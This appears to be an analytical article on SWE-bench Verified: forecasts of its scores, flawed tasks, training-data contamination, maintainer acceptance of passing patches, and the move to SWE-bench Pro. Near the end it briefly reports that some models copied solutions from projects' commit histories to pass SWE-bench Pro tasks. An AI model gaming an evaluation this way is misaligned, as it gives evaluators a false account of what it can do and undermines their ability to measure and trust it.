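Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast without surveying anyone, by assuming that models improve steadily in general ability and that this ability determines the benchmark score. They measured ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model's Elo rating rises when its answer is chosen, and rises more when the other model is highly rated.

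The method has two steps. The researchers first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the leading models by release date, where a leading model is one that no earlier model had beaten. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, using all the models they had tested:

Elo = a × date + b

score = σ(c × Elo + d), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To forecast a score, one puts a future date into the first equation and the resulting rating into the second. Together, the equations imply that the odds of solving a task (the share solved divided by the share failed) grow by the same factor every month. The score rises more slowly as it nears 100%.

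Before using the method, the forecasters tested six variants on 38 older models, fitting each variant to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The variant that used Elo had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on leading models. Replacing Elo with a summary of results on several benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but those results weren't available for every leading model. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points.

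The forecasters made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The lower one used only results from their own simple scaffold, which gave each of 17 models two command-line tools and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public one. The higher forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards.

The higher forecast was fairly accurate. It gave 85–87% for January 2026, when the record was 80.9%, and tests on older models had suggested that the error could be well above that. Pimpale and colleagues also expected a score of 90% around March 2026 (95% confidence interval October 2025 to September 2027), and it came on 7 April. Progress was less smooth than the equations imply. The odds of solving a task grew by a factor of about 2.6 between December 2024 and November 2025, then by a factor of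 5.7 in the next eight months.

The lower forecast of 54–55% for January 2026 was far too low. The SWE-bench team's simple scaffold had already reached 65% in July 2025, and its best result in February 2026 was 76.8%. The forecast was based on a different simple scaffold, but that can hardly explain an error of more than 20 points. The researchers expected a gap of at least 30 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but by early 2026 the SWE-bench team's best result was only about four points below the record. They had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which probably needed much less help from a scaffold.

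### When would scores reach 75%, 90% and 95%?

Nine Metaculus forecasters predicted the date of a 75% score, with a median of 29 July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 had passed 75% in May with parallel attempts, and the public leaderboard showed 75.2% around 1 July. In the developers' single-attempt figures, GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75% in September. The median is within about two months of all these dates. The forecast was still very uncertain, with a quarter of the probability after September 2026.

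The forecasts for 90% were too early. The estimate from 15 forecasters on Metaculus was 7 January 2026, exactly three months before Mythos Preview's score.

Amodei expected it even sooner. In late 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that models had gone from 3% to 50% in ten months and that "in another year we'll probably be at 90%". Later in the interview he said he expected "at least 90%" in another ten months. He said "SWE-bench", but the 50% matches the 49.0% that Anthropic had just reported on SWE-bench Verified. Ten months later the record was at most 77.2%, and after a year it was 80.9%. An Anthropic model was the first to reach 90%, about a year and a half after the interview.

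Amodei hedged both predictions, but he based them on a flawed trend. SWE-bench Verified did not exist in January 2024, so the 3% score almost certainly came from the original SWE-bench. Switching to Verified's screened tasks was enough to double GPT-4o's score. Part of the rise from 3% to 50% therefore came from changing the test, and that gain could not recur the next year.

Forecasters were too cautious about when AI would reach 95%, at least at first. In Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, five traders had put 41% on 2026 and 4% on 2025, so they thought it slightly more likely than not that the score would come after 2026. By the time the market had eight traders, the probability for 2026 had risen to 82%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% in June 2026.

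### The move to SWE-bench Pro

Few points were left to gain on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters needed a harder test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro as developers did the same. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

When the Manifold market *Top SWE-Bench Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* opened, the best score was 43.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025. In 2026 its 15 traders expected a top score of 86.2% and gave a 44% chance to a score of 90% or more. One trader objected that the forecast was far too high, because GPT-5.4 had improved on GPT-5.2 by only about two points in three months. On SWE-bench Verified, the same reasoning would have led to a good forecast for the end of 2025 but a very poor one for April 2026.

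The market settles on 1 January 2027, based only on the official leaderboard of Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro. A developer's own announcement won't count, so the result will also depend on which models are on the leaderboard by then.

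## How much does a higher score say about coding ability?

A model that scores 96% can't necessarily do 96% of similar coding work. The screening missed some unfair tests, which still lower scores. Many of the fixes also appear in models' training data, and tests can pass code that a project would reject, both of which inflate scores.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's 2024 screening did not catch every unfair task. For its February 2026 notice, OpenAI re-examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

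The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a "narrow" test, which requires a detail that the issue doesn't mention. One example is pylint-4551, a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for Pylint's program diagrams to reflect type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. A solution that uses another name fails with an import error before any test runs.

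Another 18.8% had "wide" tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. For sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

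The 5–10% estimate from Epoch AI is much lower. Brand and Denain checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They got about 6% by applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks, and 10% by extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved. They used strict criteria to get an upper bound, yet OpenAI found a much higher rate of flaws in a larger and probably easier pool. The two teams probably disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website but still quotes its old estimate.

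METR asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work in only one of them. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%. The figure also measures something different from OpenAI's, because an unfair test changes a result only when the model has written an otherwise good patch, and many of these patches were presumably wrong.

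Claude Opus 5 failed only about 20 of the 500 tasks, so it passed at least about 62 of the 82 flawed ones. If all 82 had been impossible for a model working only from the issue and the code, such a model could have solved at most 418 tasks, or 83.6%. That limit would have explained why scores had earlier stalled just above 80%.

The model may have remembered the missing details from training, or it may have guessed them. The tests for pylint-4551 import `get_annotation` alongside a function named `get_visibility`, so a model that copies the project's naming habits has a fair chance of picking the right name. Guessing is a poor explanation for a case like sympy-18199, where a solver would have to fix two bugs that nobody had mentioned. Some tasks may also have been solvable despite their flaws. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and o3 may have solved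 some of them in some of its 64 runs. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 62, but memory probably accounts for a good part of them.

The flaws matter much less for the overall rise in scores than for the final part of it. The table shows the lowest and highest scores each model could have had on the other 418 tasks, depending on how many of the 82 flawed ones it passed.

| Model | Score on all 500 | Lowest possible on the 418 | Highest possible on the 418 |
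|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 33.2% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 80.9% | 77% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 96.0% | 95% | 100% |

From GPT-4o to Opus 5, the score on the 418 tasks rose by at least 55 points, regardless of how the models did on the flawed tasks. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the rise could have been from zero to 23 points. If Opus 4.5 passed 31 flawed tasks, the number OpenAI reports for GPT-5.2, then it scored about 89% on the 418, and Opus 5 scored at least 6 points higher.

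### What the models had already seen

Those 31 tasks were among the first signs of contamination that OpenAI noticed in its own models. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled an "`edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The parameter was added in Django 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew Django's release notes. A Django expert might know this too, but a model working on a new bug can't recall a fix that hasn't been written yet.

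OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, issue, gold patch and hidden tests, and 15 turns to elicit details from another model. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply and could write the opening words of the target's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strong cases. All three targets reproduced details of some tasks.

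The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID django-11099. It produced a close version of the issue and the exact change to the pattern that Django uses to check usernames.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The gold patch deletes these lines, so a model attempting the task would see them in the codebase anyway.
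- GPT-5.2 received part of the issue text for django-11451 and wrote the same two new lines as the gold patch. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function. Its version would reject logins that supply the username under a custom field name.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks or the code behind them. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, and OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were contaminated or estimate how many points contamination added.

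*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models for memorization by asking which file needed changing to fix an issue. The models saw the project's name and the issue's text, but not the code they should need to answer. The best model, o3, was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and PyTorch, the paper gives a best result of 53%, although its chart shows two models slightly higher. Without the issues that mention a file or an import statement, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on mostly newer tasks from the same 12 projects, and 47% on the outside projects.

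They also deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) in the models' answers matched the real code. For the newer tasks and those from outside SWE-bench, the highest figure was 18%. In a third test, models saw only the lines just before each change and had to write what came next. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks.

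Some of these gaps can be explained without memorization. The 2024 screening removed vague issues, so the right file should be easier to guess in SWE-bench Verified than in the rest of SWE-bench. The third test had no comparison set, and many gold patches are only a few lines long, so some exact matches could be due to chance. The drop on newer tasks from the same projects is harder to explain without memorization. But the models weren't trying to solve tasks in any of these tests, so we can't tell from the results how many points memorization added to their scores.

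Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, by disguising the codebases and having models solve the tasks again. Their software rewords the issue, renames the project's own files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), shuffles the order of definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behavior. The software translates the names in the model's commands back to the originals, and the usual hidden tests grade the result.

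| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on the full set. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The models mostly had trouble navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

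The disguise may also make the tasks harder for a solver with no memory of the project, because "Ledger" is a worse name than "Query" for something that queries a database. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%. But that is only 19 solved tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as before would have been four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The 6 to 14 points are therefore a rough and probably high estimate of how much familiarity raised these models' scores.

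In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether memorisation explained the model's higher scores. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability that the solver had memorised the answer, ignoring similarities that any competent solver would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

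Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement, but acknowledged that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder tasks. In one case the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the official one. The check is useful, but it compares two models that may both have seen the answers, so it tests Mythos Preview's lead and not its score. It also looks for copied code, so it could miss a model that remembers only what a fix must do and writes its own version. Stronger support comes from other tests, where Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 by 24.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and by 16.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

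Contamination affects the trend in scores only if it grows from older models to newer ones. GPT-4o was also trained on these projects, and Liang and colleagues found that it reproduced a changed passage exactly in about 18% of tasks, compared with 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Even if contamination added 14 points to Opus 5's score and nothing to GPT-4o's, the rise between them would still be about 48 points. A 14-point difference would, however, be enough to reorder most of the models released since mid-2025.

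### Would a project accept the patch?

A patch can pass every test and still be badly written, or break something the tests don't cover. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work.

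Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers would have accepted their patches on about 21%. Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers raises the second figure to a little over 30%. METR puts the remaining gap at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The maintainers objected to some patches over style or the project's conventions, and to others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

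The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow. The newer Claude models also tended to fail for less serious reasons, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

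METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too large. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The study includes no model from 2026, so the gap could be quite different for a model that scores 96%.

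The benchmark's tasks also limit what a high score shows. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that a score near the maximum would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. They noted that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier and that the benchmark doesn't test engineers' work designing systems or dealing with vague requests. METR's results suggest that "on their own" needs qualifying, since a maintainer may still have to send a model's patch back.

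### OpenAI's replacement had the same problem

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February 2026, it said that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that differences of a few points between leading models no longer indicated much about coding ability. Mythos Preview's gain six weeks later was far larger than a few points.

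OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro until better private tests were available. Its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had produced a complete gold patch word for word. The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286, and their judgements put the number of broken tasks at 249.

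Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that demand unstated details. Other tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. About another quarter of the tasks have faults that should make them harder. If all of those tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best score was already 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so here too models were passing tasks that reviewers thought unfair.

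The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change. CAIS saw similar behaviour in its own runs, so it hid the history and blocked access to GitHub.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write to test models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for any benchmark, including the private ones that companies now quote. Each published score would come with the results of a manual review, a list of the unstated details that the tests require, the steps taken against leaks, and, where some tasks are cleaner than others, a second score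 on the cleaner ones.

Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without saying which tasks had failed the audit. If it identified those tasks, anyone could calculate how much of the rise from 80.9% to 96.0% came from the 82 flawed ones. However, a public list of hidden requirements could end up in the training data of future models. That matters little for SWE-bench Verified, whose answers have been public for years, but a new benchmark would have to keep such a list private while it was in use.
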